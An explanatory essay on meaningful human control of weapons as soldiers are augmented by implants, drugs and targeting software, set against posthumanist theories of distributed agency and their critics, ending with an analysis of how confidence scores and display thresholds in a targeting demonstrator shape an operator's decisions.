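# Human agency and human control when people and machines act as one system

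## What does the dispute about human control concern?

In debates about weapons and other automated systems, human control means a person's power to determine, for reasons they understand, whether and how a system acts. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about how much human control the use of force requires. Most of them assume that humans and machines are distinct enough for one to control the other. Posthumanism, a family of theories from philosophy and feminist thought, questions that assumption. The two discussions now overlap on drugs, wearable devices, decision software and brain implants, because these alter the person whose control the rules rely on.

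### A rifle and an implant

When a soldier shoots at an enemy fighter with a rifle, it is easy to say what "the human controls the weapon" means. The soldier sees the fighter, decides to shoot and pulls the trigger, and the rifle turns that movement into a shot. He can give his reason for firing, and he could have chosen not to fire. If the rifle goes off without him touching the trigger, he has lost control of it, and the fault lies in the rifle.

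*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal study of brain–computer interfaces (devices that turn recorded brain signals into commands for a machine), describes a different soldier, who has a neural implant and operates a machine gun on an unmanned ground vehicle. He turns the vehicle's camera to look for targets, and when he finds one, he imagines pushing a button with his right hand. A computer recognises the resulting brain signals and authorises the vehicle to fire. The soldier still looks, judges and chooses, but he doesn't move a finger, and software has to infer his command from his brain activity. Saying that he controls the gun now means, among other things, that the software reads his signals correctly and that he produces the right thought only when he intends to fire. Koecke also considers a harder case, in which the interface picks up the brain's reaction to a target before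 the soldier is aware of it.

Koecke argues that the implant changes the soldier's legal position. An enemy who captures a rifle can use it, but the gun on the vehicle only works with this particular soldier, whose brain replaces the button that fires an ordinary weapon. Koecke concludes that the soldier becomes part of a weapon system, so states have to review the legality of the whole system, including him. In Koecke's view, the soldier does not become a weapon himself, because he keeps his freedom of action, and he remains a combatant with a combatant's duties.

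The point about capture seems weak. A rifle with a fingerprint lock would be just as useless to the enemy, but nobody would call its owner a component of the rifle. The location of the trigger matters more, because with the implant, a single event in the soldier's brain is both his order to fire and part of the firing mechanism. It is therefore no longer obvious where the person stops and what he controls begins.

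Writers disagree about how near such weapons are. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls the military integration of these interfaces "an impending reality". In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) place military use at a very early stage, with much of the research still in the laboratories of a few countries. They expect device limits, signal degradation in living tissue and gaps in brain science to keep hampering the advanced types. Their more cautious view looks better founded, though the conceptual problem does not depend on how near the weapons are.

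### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on the review of new weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The organisation replied the next month in a policy paper, *Killer Robots*, that the pledge ruled out very little. Even an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, has a human who set some of its mission parameters. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had also described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal provided that the controlling system applied the law of war properly.

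Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for proposing a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- Action: a human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

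The words "individual attacks" matter a good deal because they prevent one approval at the start of a mission from covering a series of attacks, each of which needs fresh thought about target and context. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that the phrase "meaningful human control" was coming into use without those words, so that one speaker might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions and another control over each attack.

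A human can have control over a weapon without picking every target by eye. Article 36's memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), uses the example of sensor-fused munitions, which search an area for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strike the first match. Tractors and school buses have warm engines too. The commander cannot choose among the objects in the area after launch, but she does choose the area, and if it is small and the time window is short, she can know what else is likely to be there. Her control comes from this knowledge and from the limits she sets in advance. The memorandum also describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is "in the loop" and takes a positive action for every shot, but has no meaningful control.

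In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes stated these ideas as two premises. They wrote the paper to brief delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

1. People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
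2. A human who simply presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

The premises cover what falls short of control but leave open what would be enough. Roff and Moyes acknowledge this, saying that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to agree on a definition. Governments had still not agreed on one when they held treaty talks in 2026. Roff and Moyes suggest predictable, reliable and transparent technology; a user who understands the intended outcome, the device and the context; a person who can act and intervene in time; and a standard of accountability. These suggestions are based on a view of technology as a tool that turns a user's intent into outcomes.

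The premise about the fire button is the one that causes trouble for operators altered by drugs or implanted electrodes. If the law requires the person pressing the button to act with clarity and awareness, the operator's state of mind becomes part of the test, and so does the source of whatever the operator is aware of. Drugs and electrodes would not matter if the law required only that a human press the button.

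### What augmentation changes

Mantellassi and Madziwa define augmentation broadly, as the use of science and technology to enhance soldiers' minds and bodies beyond what health requires. An augmented operator is a person whose perception, thinking or action is extended or altered by such means. If decision software also counts as augmentation, the main kinds correspond roughly to the stages of an operator's work, as follows.

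| Augmentation | What it does | Stage it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Alter alertness, concentration or memory | The condition in which the person perceives and decides; no machine takes over a step |
| Worn sensors and displays | Put information before the eyes; track signs of strain or waning attention | Perceiving, and what commanders know about the operator |
| Decision-support software | Proposes or ranks options, such as targets | Deciding |
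| Implants and other brain–computer interfaces | Carry commands out of the brain, or signals into it | Acting when signals flow out; perceiving and deciding when they flow in |

In practice, the stages overlap. Glasses that outline one vehicle in red show the wearer something, but they also partly select the target. A device's closeness to the brain is a poor guide to how much of the person's role it takes over. The implant in Koecke's example replaces only the soldier's finger and leaves the looking and judging to the soldier, whereas a list of targets on an ordinary screen may settle most of the decision before the operator has read it.

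Interfaces that send information into the brain raise different concerns. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that connecting soldiers to AI systems this way could obscure where machine input ends and human judgement starts. They add that faster exchange between soldier and system could leave less time for human thought and give algorithms more influence. They also mention, as one of the more speculative uses, an implant through which commanders could influence a soldier's emotions and decisions. A human would still be in control in that case, but it would be the commander rather than the soldier holding the weapon.

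Armed forces have a practical motive for augmenting soldiers, because sensors and AI-enabled systems produce too much data, too quickly, for soldiers to absorb. Some of the writers whom Mantellassi and Madziwa survey call the human the least efficient element in the system. Augmentation might help people keep up and stay involved in decisions made at machine speed, but it may also make it hard to tell what they contributed to those decisions.

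### Humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism

How worrying this is depends on what one thinks a human agent is. Most weapons policy assumes a humanist picture, in which a self-contained person takes in the facts, deliberates and then acts on the outside world. In this picture, a machine may supply facts and carry out orders, but the person does the reasoning. Article 36 comes close to stating this view when it defines meaningful human control as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

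The rival movements of transhumanism and posthumanism both use the word "posthuman", and readers new to the subject often confuse them. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, complained that the word had become an umbrella term for so many schools that it confused experts as well as outsiders. Negro (2025), in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, separates two meanings. Transhumanists use the word for a new being, a further step in evolution, while posthumanists use it for a new framework for interpreting the world, which replaces the idea of "the human" that they consider inadequate or mistaken.

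Transhumanism is the programme of improving people by technology. *Philosophical Posthumanism by Francesca Ferrando*, a review in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, reduces it to one premise, that modifying the human organism through technology is a good idea, and notes that Marxists, liberals, libertarians and Christians have all adopted it. Transhumanism keeps the humanist idea of the agent and extends what the agent can do, so a transhumanist can see the soldier with the implant as the same person with greater abilities.

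Posthumanists doubt that there was ever a self-contained person to equip with technology. The legal scholar Matilda Arvidsson (2024), in *Posthuman Feminism as a Theoretical and Methodological Approach to International Law*, distinguishes her position from transhumanism and its ethics of enhancement. She discusses a photograph of a soldier that shows little besides helmet, uniform, weapon and a few fingertips, and asks where the human starts and where the rest begins. She sees no easy answer if the soldier also takes drugs and receives electrical stimulation to work better with the weapon, and the treaties on the conduct of war do not define "the human". She regards the "human in the loop" as a theoretical fiction, an idealised figure that lawyers use to make the rules work. She thinks it may no longer be possible to distinguish meaningfully between the categories "human" and "weapon", but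 she does not claim that implants have produced a new species of fighter.

Transhumanists and posthumanists are both fond of the cyborg, which is one reason people confuse them, but they hold opposing views of control. Enhancing operators so that they can master faster weapons is a transhumanist project, and it depends on the separate, deliberating controller that posthumanists question.

### The puzzle

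Put together, these positions produce a puzzle that takes three lines to state:

1. Control seems to need a controller and a separate thing that the controller controls.
2. Posthumanists deny that human and machine are separate in this way.
3. So either human control of such machines is impossible, or the concept of control must change.

Either conclusion would matter outside philosophy. If human control is impossible, no army can meet the demand that weapons stay under it. If the concept of control has to change, somebody must say what replaces it and whether the replacement still protects the people at whom the weapon is aimed. However, the argument depends heavily on the word "separate". People ordinarily speak of controlling their hands and tempers, neither of which is a separate object in the way a rifle is. And even if nature fixes no boundary between soldier and machine, people might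 still be able to draw a useful one.

One question is whether the concept of human control applies at all to a person and a machine that work as one system. Another, easily confused with it, is whether a particular operator has such control. The concept applies to Article 36's button-presser, but he lacks control because he does not know what he is firing at. Better information, more time or a different interface might give him control. If posthumanists are correct that the concept does not apply to joined systems, no such improvement would help, and lawyers would need another standard.

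The two questions need different evidence. An operator's control on a given day depends on what he knew, how long he had and whether he could have stopped the shot. Counting good and bad shots cannot settle whether "control" makes sense for a joined system, because that depends on what the word requires. Koecke keeps the two questions apart when discussing the soldier who imagines pressing a button. Koecke counts him as part of the weapon system but still finds that he can comply with the law on targeting, because he can hesitate, reflect and observe before he fires. A posthumanist may object that this verdict reintroduces, without saying so, the self-contained agent that the implant had called into doubt. But the verdict does at least mean that joining a person and a machine into one system is not enough to show a lack of control.

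## What do posthumanist writers mean by agency?

In everyday English, and in most philosophy and social science, an agent is somebody who acts on purpose. She has a goal, chooses a way of reaching it and could explain the choice. Posthumanist writers use the word more widely, but they do not all widen it to the same extent. Their work contains three claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. Formation: relations with other people and things make an agent what it is.
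2. Distribution: the capacity to act belongs to an assemblage, a changing arrangement of people, devices, data and procedures that produces effects together.
3. Continuity: humans and things differ only in degree.

A writer can accept the formation claim and reject the continuity claim, as at least one prominent writer does. Critics often overlook this possibility, and so do some posthumanists.

### How relations form an agent

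The cyborg is the best-known picture of an agent without clear boundaries. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (first published in 1985), Haraway (1991) defined it as a hybrid of machine and organism that belongs to social reality as well as to fiction. She found cyborgs in medicine, in factories and above all in modern war, with its systems of command, control, communications and intelligence. She counted herself and her readers as cyborgs. She thought late twentieth-century machines had blurred the line between the natural and the artificial, and between what develops by itself and what is designed. Her cyborg has no origin story in which a pure, unified human existed first and machines were added later.

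Haraway called "A Cyborg Manifesto" an ironic political myth, and the essay asserts, more than it argues, that the boundary between organism and machine is leaky. But she asked for responsibility in constructing boundaries as well as pleasure in confusing them, so she evidently expected people to keep drawing them.

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti put the same idea in more academic terms in 2013. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises her view as being that the posthuman subject comes into being through its dealings with humans, nonhumans and technology. In 2025, Braidotti applied this to AI, calling for an "affirmative ethics as a communal praxis" in response to a "posthuman convergence" of digital, environmental and social systems. Her proposal concerns how people should live among such systems and does not by itself credit an AI system with any particular capacity.

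The anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to the subject by filming pairs of first-time users as they struggled with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. Its designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the display moved to the next instruction when a button press or an opened cover matched the plan. The users talked, pointed, guessed and changed their minds, but the machine could not detect any of this. Sometimes a user misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something the plan allowed, so the display moved on and the mistake became apparent only some steps later. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource for dealing with the situation in front of them, but that plans do not determine what they do.

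Twenty years later Suchman expanded the book as *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). By then she held that people and machines shape each other. Designers build an idea of the user into the device, and users adjust their behaviour, and sometimes their understanding of the task, to suit it. But she also held that the two sides do this differently. At the copier, the people had to repair the misunderstandings, because they could draw on nearly everything that happened in the room and the software could draw on only a handful of signals. She insists more than most posthumanists on this inequality, probably in part because she based her account on filmed behaviour.

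Karen Barad, a physicist who turned to philosophy, denies that people and machines are separate to begin with. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (Zhu, Sanches and colleagues, 2025) explains that the word "interaction" presupposes separate entities that then affect one another. Barad's alternative, "intra-action", treats observer, instrument and observed thing as one phenomenon. The practice of observing divides that phenomenon so that one part counts as the agent and another as the object, a division Barad calls an agential cut. On this view, agency is something that happens within the phenomenon rather than something a person or device possesses.

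In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad illustrates the idea with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person stands in a dark room with a stick. If she holds it loosely and feels it with her fingers, the stick is the object she examines. If she grips it firmly and taps her way across the room, it is part of the means by which she examines the floor. How she holds the stick determines whether it is the object or part of the means, and there is no further fact about which it really is. Barad's wider argument rests on measurement in quantum physics, and it is doubtful how much of that applies to people and their equipment, but the stick example does not depend on it.

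A cut can also separate two states of the same person. Zhu and colleagues examine several technologies, including the Oura ring, which classifies the wearer's state of well-being from sensor data. They criticise models of this kind for treating health and illness as opposites, which leaves little room for uncertain transitions between them. The designers have to choose the dividing line because the wearer's body does not supply one. They would also have to choose it for a worn sensor that reported whether a soldier was too tired to keep watching a screen.

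### How an assemblage acts

The sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour argued that the agent is often something larger than a single person. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), which incorporates his earlier article *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he starts from two American slogans. Campaigners against unrestricted gun sales say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. The campaigners' slogan implies that the gun turns a decent citizen into a criminal, while the association's implies that the gun is a neutral tool for doing what its owner already wanted to do. Latour thinks both are mistaken because they assume that the citizen and the gun each had a fixed nature before they came together.

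Latour gives the example of an angry man who wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so he makes a detour and picks up a gun. Three things can then happen. The man may pursue his original goal, in which case the gun is only a tool. He may drift towards the use the gun was designed for. Or, more commonly in Latour's opinion, a new goal appears. The man wanted only to injure somebody, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill. The gun changes too, because it is now aimed at somebody instead of lying in a drawer. Latour concludes that the actor is a third thing, a "citizen-gun". Because "agent" is an odd word for a gun, he calls all participants in an action "actants", whether they are human or not.

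He then argues more generally that action is a property of the whole association, so "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." Some members of an association may be far away or long dead. Engineers who lay a speed bump across a campus road get drivers to slow down to protect their suspension, even if the drivers don't care about the students. The bump still slows drivers at night, when the engineers are at home.

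The gun story is weak evidence. Whether holding a gun changes what people intend is a factual question, and Latour himself warns that the book is not about new facts. Even if holding a gun did make a man want someone dead, it would not follow that the intention belongs to the man and the gun together, because only the man wants anything.

Distributed agency looks more convincing when nobody intended the outcome. In *Vibrant Matter*, the political theorist Jane Bennett applies the idea to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada and shut down over a hundred power plants. Her explanation centers on reactive power, which maintains the voltage that useful power depends on but does not itself turn a motor. Reactive power fades over distance, so plants have to generate it close to where customers need it, and a plant that generates more of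 it has less useful power to sell.

A 1992 American law separated the production of electricity from its distribution. Long-distance trade in electricity grew, and the heavily loaded lines consumed more reactive power, which transmission companies could not compel the plants to provide. In August 2003 several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline for initially unrelated reasons, which altered the flow of current. A brush fire burnt one line, other lines touched trees, and the load on the remaining lines grew until they failed in turn. Within one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected from the grid. The power flowing along the southern shore of the lake reversed direction and ran in a huge loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan.

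Bennett attributes this to the combined effects of legislators, energy traders, consumers, safety mechanisms, trees and electrons, rather than to a single doer. None of them could steer the result, which in her view was more than the sum of what each could have done alone. She calls such a grouping an "assemblage", a term she takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. She does not treat all its members as equal, because power is concentrated at some points of an assemblage more than at others.

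This describes an accident well, but a missile strike is different because somebody intends it. We therefore can't conclude from the blackout that an intended act has no author.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles has an account of agency that fits weapons better. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as any process, conscious or not, that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning. A plant or a program that controls traffic lights can be cognitive in this sense, but a stone cannot. People and devices form a "cognitive assemblage" when they exchange interpretations and affect one another's decisions. Hayles applies this idea to military drones. When a drone is remotely piloted, a human crew and technical systems already share the work of interpretation. A more autonomous drone does more of this work, though people still design it, deploy it and set its task.

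Hayles's assemblages are much narrower than Bennett's. A brush fire can affect what a cognitive assemblage does, but it takes no part in the assemblage's decisions because it doesn't interpret anything.

### Do humans and things differ only in degree?

Bennett describes agency as spread along a continuum that runs from electron flows to members of Congress. She admits that humans can experience themselves as forming intentions, and that they can stand back from their actions and reflect on them. But she treats this as one power among many, and she suspects that things helped produce it. Following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she suggests that our ancestors began to reflect when they used stone tools, because a tool preserved a trace of the need it had met and drew attention to its next use.

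At times her continuity claim rests more on her choice of words than on her evidence. She writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot", but current divides among the available lines according to physical laws, and engineers can calculate the result if they know the state of the network. The current looped around Lake Erie instead of following the route buyers and sellers had in mind, but that does not mean the electrons had a preference.

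According to Pasandi and Pasandi, Hayles proposes a different scale, a continuum from bacteria to AI. They write that in her work up to 2025, the year of her book *Bacteria to AI*, she identifies nonconscious cognition in both organisms and technical systems. Stones are not on this continuum, so she accepts continuity between organisms and computers but not between humans and things in general.

Latour's position is less clear. His "symmetry" between humans and nonhumans is primarily a rule about where an inquiry should begin. He writes that finished human subjects and respectable objects cannot be his starting point but may be his point of arrival, so an investigator could still conclude that humans and nonhumans differ in kind. But he has little patience with people who reach that conclusion early. He considers the objection that women make computer chips but no computer has ever made a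 woman, and replies that common sense is not the safest guide here and that a whole series of practices lies behind any apparent prime mover.

The formation claim, that people and things shape each other, does not imply the continuity claim, that they differ only in degree. Language forms a child's mind, and she and other speakers gradually change the language, but only the speakers can want things. The inference needs the further premise that whatever shapes an agent must be the same kind of thing as the agent. That premise looks false, and Suchman's observations at the copier count against it. Distribution does not imply continuity either. A concert depends on the players, the instruments and the hall together, but of these only the players can have an opinion about the tempo.

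The table shows where each writer stands. Some of the entries are matters of interpretation, particularly in the last column.

| Writer | Formation | Distribution | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haraway | Yes | Not argued in the manifesto | Calls the boundary with machines ambiguous, but proposes no scale |
| Braidotti | Yes | Yes | Leans towards it |
| Suchman | Yes | Yes, with unequal parts | No |
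| Barad | Yes; nothing separate exists before the relation | Yes, as an activity that no member owns | Practices draw the line between humans and things |
| Latour | Yes | Yes | As a rule of method |
| Bennett | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hayles | Yes | Yes, among members that interpret information | Only between organisms and computers |

### One drone crew, three claims

Suppose a pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station and follow a truck on a screen. Software outlines moving vehicles and ranks them by how closely they resemble earlier targets. It has just ranked this truck first. The sensor operator thinks the truck looks suspicious, and the pilot fires a missile that destroys it.

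If the formation claim is correct, it matters how the operator learned to recognise a suspicious truck. She learned on this display, with the software's outlines, and the engineers trained the software on the decisions of earlier crews like hers. Her agreement with the software is therefore a weaker check on it than it seems. An account that begins when she looks at the screen leaves out this history. The formation claim is still compatible with saying that she judges and the pilot decides.

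The distribution claim is about the strike itself. The pilot could not have found the truck without the camera, the data link, the ranking and the analysts who chose the search area, and none of these would have destroyed it without the others. On this view, "the pilot hit the truck" is convenient shorthand, like the headlines about a woman going into space that Latour complains about. Anyone who wants to prevent the next bad strike therefore has to examine the search area, the ranking threshold and the time the crew had, as well as the pilot. The claim also makes it harder to say when somebody decided to destroy the truck, because each earlier choice had narrowed the options.

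Under the continuity claim, the pilot's decision and the software's ranking are also the same kind of contribution, differing only in amount. This claim is much more radical than the other two because, if it were true, a better program could in principle supply whatever the pilot supplies, and a rule requiring a human would merely favour one component over another. Neither of the weaker claims has this result. Even if the crew's equipment has formed their judgement and the strike is the work of the whole assemblage, the pilot may still be the only member who can wonder whether there are children in the truck and hold fire for that reason.

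### Agency or consequences?

Some critics suspect that the whole debate rests on an ambiguity. Saying that a gun or a power line has "agency" may mean only that it has effects, which nobody doubted. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, the anthropologist Alf Hornborg (2017) argues for keeping the distinctions between subject and object and between sentient and non-sentient beings. On his view, a gun may have enormous consequences, but it does not act, because it feels nothing and wants nothing.

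Hornborg also makes a political argument based on fetishism, Marx's term for the mistake of treating relations between people as if they were powers of things. A machine seems to work by its own ingenuity, but its owner can run it only because world markets supply fuel, materials and labour at favourable prices. People who credit the machine with agency overlook who gains and who loses from these arrangements. Hornborg concludes that a theory can expose exploitation only if it distinguishes subjects from objects. He observes that posthumanists find the charge of fetishism condescending, whereas Marxists regard the concept as emancipatory.

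Posthumanist writers and their critic Hornborg oppose similar things. Hornborg (2019), in *Subjects versus Objects*, describes distributed agency as a strong movement in the human sciences against the picture of a human subject who acts on passive objects. Hornborg (2026), in the Spanish version of his article *Objects Don't Have Desires*, says that most of its defenders, including Barad, Bennett, Braidotti, Haraway and Latour, want to combat the modern distinctions that drive Euro-American domination. He disagrees with them about whether giving up the distinction between subjects and objects helps to do this.

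Bennett raises a version of the objection to her own view. She asks why we should speak of the agency of assemblages and not, more modestly, of their capacity to organise themselves or to participate in effects. Her first answer is that the stronger word better counters the human tendency to underestimate how far people share their powers with animals, artefacts and technologies. This may be a good tactical reason for choosing the word, but it isn't evidence that the word is accurate. Her second answer addresses accuracy. She argues that nobody knows quite what human agency is or how it operates, so nobody can be sure that nonhuman things produce their effects in a qualitatively different way.

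Our incomplete understanding of human agency does not show that it is continuous with the agency of things. Nobody fully understands memory either, but that does not mean a gate has memories because rain leaves rust on it. Bennett has also granted that humans can experience themselves as forming intentions and can reflect on what they do, and Hornborg could base his distinction on that concession alone.

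Latour offers a better reply, though it defends a more limited claim. In his lectures *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, he separates what an observer finds a material doing from the properties people later ascribe to it. Once people know a substance as "hydrophilic cotton", they can predict that it will absorb water. Before that, they can only record what it does. Someone who starts by sorting the world into agents and mere things has skipped this observation. In the case of the gun, a patient observer might find that the man's goal changed when he picked it up. "Consequence" is a poor word for that change, because the consequences of an act follow the decision to act, and here the gun has helped to shape the decision.

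Hornborg can accept that a gun without desires can alter the desires of the man who holds it, and still deny that the gun is an agent. But he cannot maintain that artefacts play a part only after a human has made up his mind. His objection is therefore compatible with the formation claim, and with a modest version of the distribution claim, on which the sources of an act may lie in many places even if only some of them have purposes. However, it seriously weakens the continuity claim.

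Sentience may still be the wrong criterion for deciding who can control a weapon, because a controller has to grasp reasons. A dog is sentient and has many desires, but it cannot consider reasons for and against launching a missile. Dividing things only into sentient and non-sentient also groups the ranking software in the drone example with guns, although the software, unlike a gun, does something that Hayles would call interpretation. Whether software could ever grasp reasons is a separate question, which studies of guns, photocopiers and power grids cannot answer.

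## How do posthumanists criticise human control of weapons?

Posthumanist writers think diplomats and lawyers usually describe autonomous weapons in a way that misunderstands autonomy. In that description, the machine gains autonomy as the person loses control, and a good treaty stops this transfer at an acceptable point. Some posthumanists add that the description draws attention to the wrong weapons, or that it takes for granted who "the human" is. Not all of these objections count against human control, and several of the writers who make them want more of it.

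### Autonomy as a property of arrangements

Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, start from the premise that killing in war can be lawful only if the people who do it can tell combatants from non-combatants. Yet armies are investing in weapons that identify targets and open fire in ways that leave no room for human deliberation, just when combatants are becoming harder to recognise. The US Department of Defense described research as "advancing" towards systems that decide and react without human interaction. Suchman and Weber object to the idea that this advance is inevitable, because particular practices, including military investment, produce these weapons, and people can intervene in those practices.

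They then trace the idea of autonomy through early cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and through a later school of robotics that built machines to learn by responding to their surroundings. They conclude that the capacity for self-directed action belongs to an arrangement of people and machines, not to a soldier or a machine alone, and that a different arrangement produces a different capacity. For example, a pilot who chooses her own search area and studies one truck for an hour can notice things that she would miss, even with the same training and authority, if software assigned her a new truck every minute.

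Suchman (2016) raises this question with diplomats in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting that April. Suchman defines autonomy as self-directed action, and considers what the need for situational awareness implies for humans, machines and complex human–machine systems. For a drone strike, this would mean asking whether the crew, sensors and software can together recognise a fighter in the time they have, not only whether the software or the pilot can.

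Suchman and Weber still defend human control of weapons. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman says that people urgently need to reinstate human deliberation in matters of life and death "precisely because" human capacities for action are increasingly inseparable from technology. This reasoning makes sense if a person's judgement depends on her equipment, since designers could then ruin her judgement without removing her from her post. Anyone who values deliberation therefore has to defend the conditions for it. The argument also depends on the assumption that only the people in the arrangement deliberate, which fits Suchman's earlier insistence that people and machines contribute unequally.

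Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) proposes in its title to expand the frame of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. Parliaments and budgets shape what an operator can do, but the wider the frame, the less it helps someone decide whether a particular operator, looking at a particular truck, had control. Article 36 insisted on human control over individual attacks for that reason.

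### The weapons that the debate overlooks

In *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Emily Jones (2018) applies a similar view of humans and machines to the treaty debate. (Xenofeminism is a strand of feminism that hopes to use technology to undo existing social identities and perhaps capitalism.) Jones argues that the usual accounts treat autonomous weapons as exceptional, as if they had little in common with other human inventions that can kill. She would rather examine how people delegate killing to a much broader range of technologies. She also thinks regulators cannot separate civil and military technology, because the two are closely linked and many technologies, including AI, can kill.

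Jones's 2023 book, *Feminist Theory of International Law*, develops the argument with the examples of soldiers on performance-enhancing drugs, soldiers wearing a system that locates gunfire, and the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators have largely nominal control. She says that humans and machines already make life-and-death decisions together in such cases, and that the debate on autonomous weapons overlooks this.

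A soldier on stimulants might hear a shot, read its direction from a device on his shoulder, turn and fire. Because he selected and attacked the target himself, no autonomous weapon was involved and a ban on such weapons would not affect him, even though the drug altered his alertness and the device showed him where to look. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality. Jones sees this as politically convenient, since a government such as Britain's can champion limits on weapons that supposedly do not exist yet while its industry continues to combine people and machines in ways those limits do not cover.

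Jones's argument holds for treaties that regulate only weapons meeting a definition of autonomy. It is weaker against the idea of meaningful human control, because discussion of that idea has included a semi-automated system from the start, in Article 36's example of a person pressing a button.

Fleur Johns, a law professor who reviewed the book on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, finds the argument persuasive but makes two criticisms. The first is that Jones "uses" posthuman feminism to make regulation more effective. Johns thinks this turns the theory into a tool that a strategic scholar controls and that never challenges or changes her thinking. In Johns's view, this restores the hierarchy of human over nonhuman that the theory was supposed to question.

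This criticism is fair as a point about consistency, but it does not affect Jones's observations. A scholar's attitude to her theory does not change how much control the Patriot's operators have. The criticism may also be awkward for posthumanists because it is hard to see how anyone could propose a law without having a purpose and choosing means to it, as the humanist agent does.

Johns's second, more serious criticism is that a robust body of law already helps to sustain the makers of advanced weapons. She mentions national and international commercial law, the international law on armed force and the NATO treaty, and names the manufacturer Raytheon as one of the beneficiaries. Saying that these technologies fly "under the radar" of the legal debate therefore wrongly suggests that law has yet to reach them. Scholars who ask only for new regulation make it seem less urgent to dismantle the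 old, and excuse law's part in the killing. Johns concludes that lawyers can both look for new rules and undo existing ones. Her criticism still corrects Jones's picture, because law already helps to hold the human–machine arrangement together.

### A vehicle marked 83 per cent

The Future Combat Air System is one such arrangement. Germany, France, Spain and Belgium planned it as a network of new and existing aircraft, drones and a shared "combat cloud", and in 2024 its planners expected it to form the core of European air forces from around 2040. In 2019, a Fraunhofer research institute and Airbus founded a German working group on the project's ethics. The group considers some automation unavoidable because a slower system would be useless against faster opponents, but it promises that an informed, aware and accountable operator will keep the overall system under control.

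The Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation built with advice from the German armed forces, illustrates how that might work. In one scenario, the operator has to find and eliminate enemy air defences using remote-controlled drones. The screen shows an aerial view with two vehicles. Software has labelled one as an SA22, a Russian air-defence vehicle, with a probability of 83 per cent, and given the other a score of 79 per cent. An enlarged picture of the first vehicle has red squares around two details, labelled "cannon" and "radar", and green ticks appear beside the abbreviations for rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The designers want her to understand why the software selected the vehicle as well as confirm the selection.

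Critics who share Suchman and Weber's view of autonomy see a dilemma in the buttons. Operators must either check all or most of the objects, which loses most of the speed that justified the system, or trust the software. If the screen shows forty vehicles and a proper check of each takes thirty seconds, checking them all takes twenty minutes, and a mobile launcher may have driven away by then.

The critics also doubt that checking would achieve much. The red squares show the operator that the software has found a radar and a cannon, but not how it recognised them or why they indicate an SA22 rather than another vehicle. If the software uses neural networks, even specialists cannot follow its working in detail.

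The display threshold is a further problem. A busy street may contain hundreds of vehicles, so the software will probably have to show only those above a certain score. In a town with 500 vehicles, ten of them launchers, a low threshold might show nine launchers and sixty lorries, giving the operator many chances to attack a lorry by mistake. A high threshold might show five launchers and four lorries, so she would never see half of the launchers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes both errors more likely, and a precise figure such as 83 per cent may strengthen this bias by looking objective.

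The choice of threshold is better described as hidden than as arbitrary, the critics' word for it. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, *w* the harm of striking a wrong vehicle and *m* the harm of missing a launcher. If striking and missing are the only options, a strike has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*w* is less than *pm*, or when *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *m*). Someone who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a miss should set the threshold at 90 per cent, and the vehicle marked 83 per cent would not reach it. The threshold therefore reflects a moral judgement about civilian lives. An engineer or a staff officer probably made that judgement months earlier, and the operator may never learn what it was.

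The percentage is also easy to misread. Even if the software's scores are well calibrated, about 17 of every 100 vehicles with this score are something else. Calibration on test images may not hold for a snow-covered town. And the percentage measures only how likely the vehicle is to be of a certain type, not whether a family is sheltering beside it.

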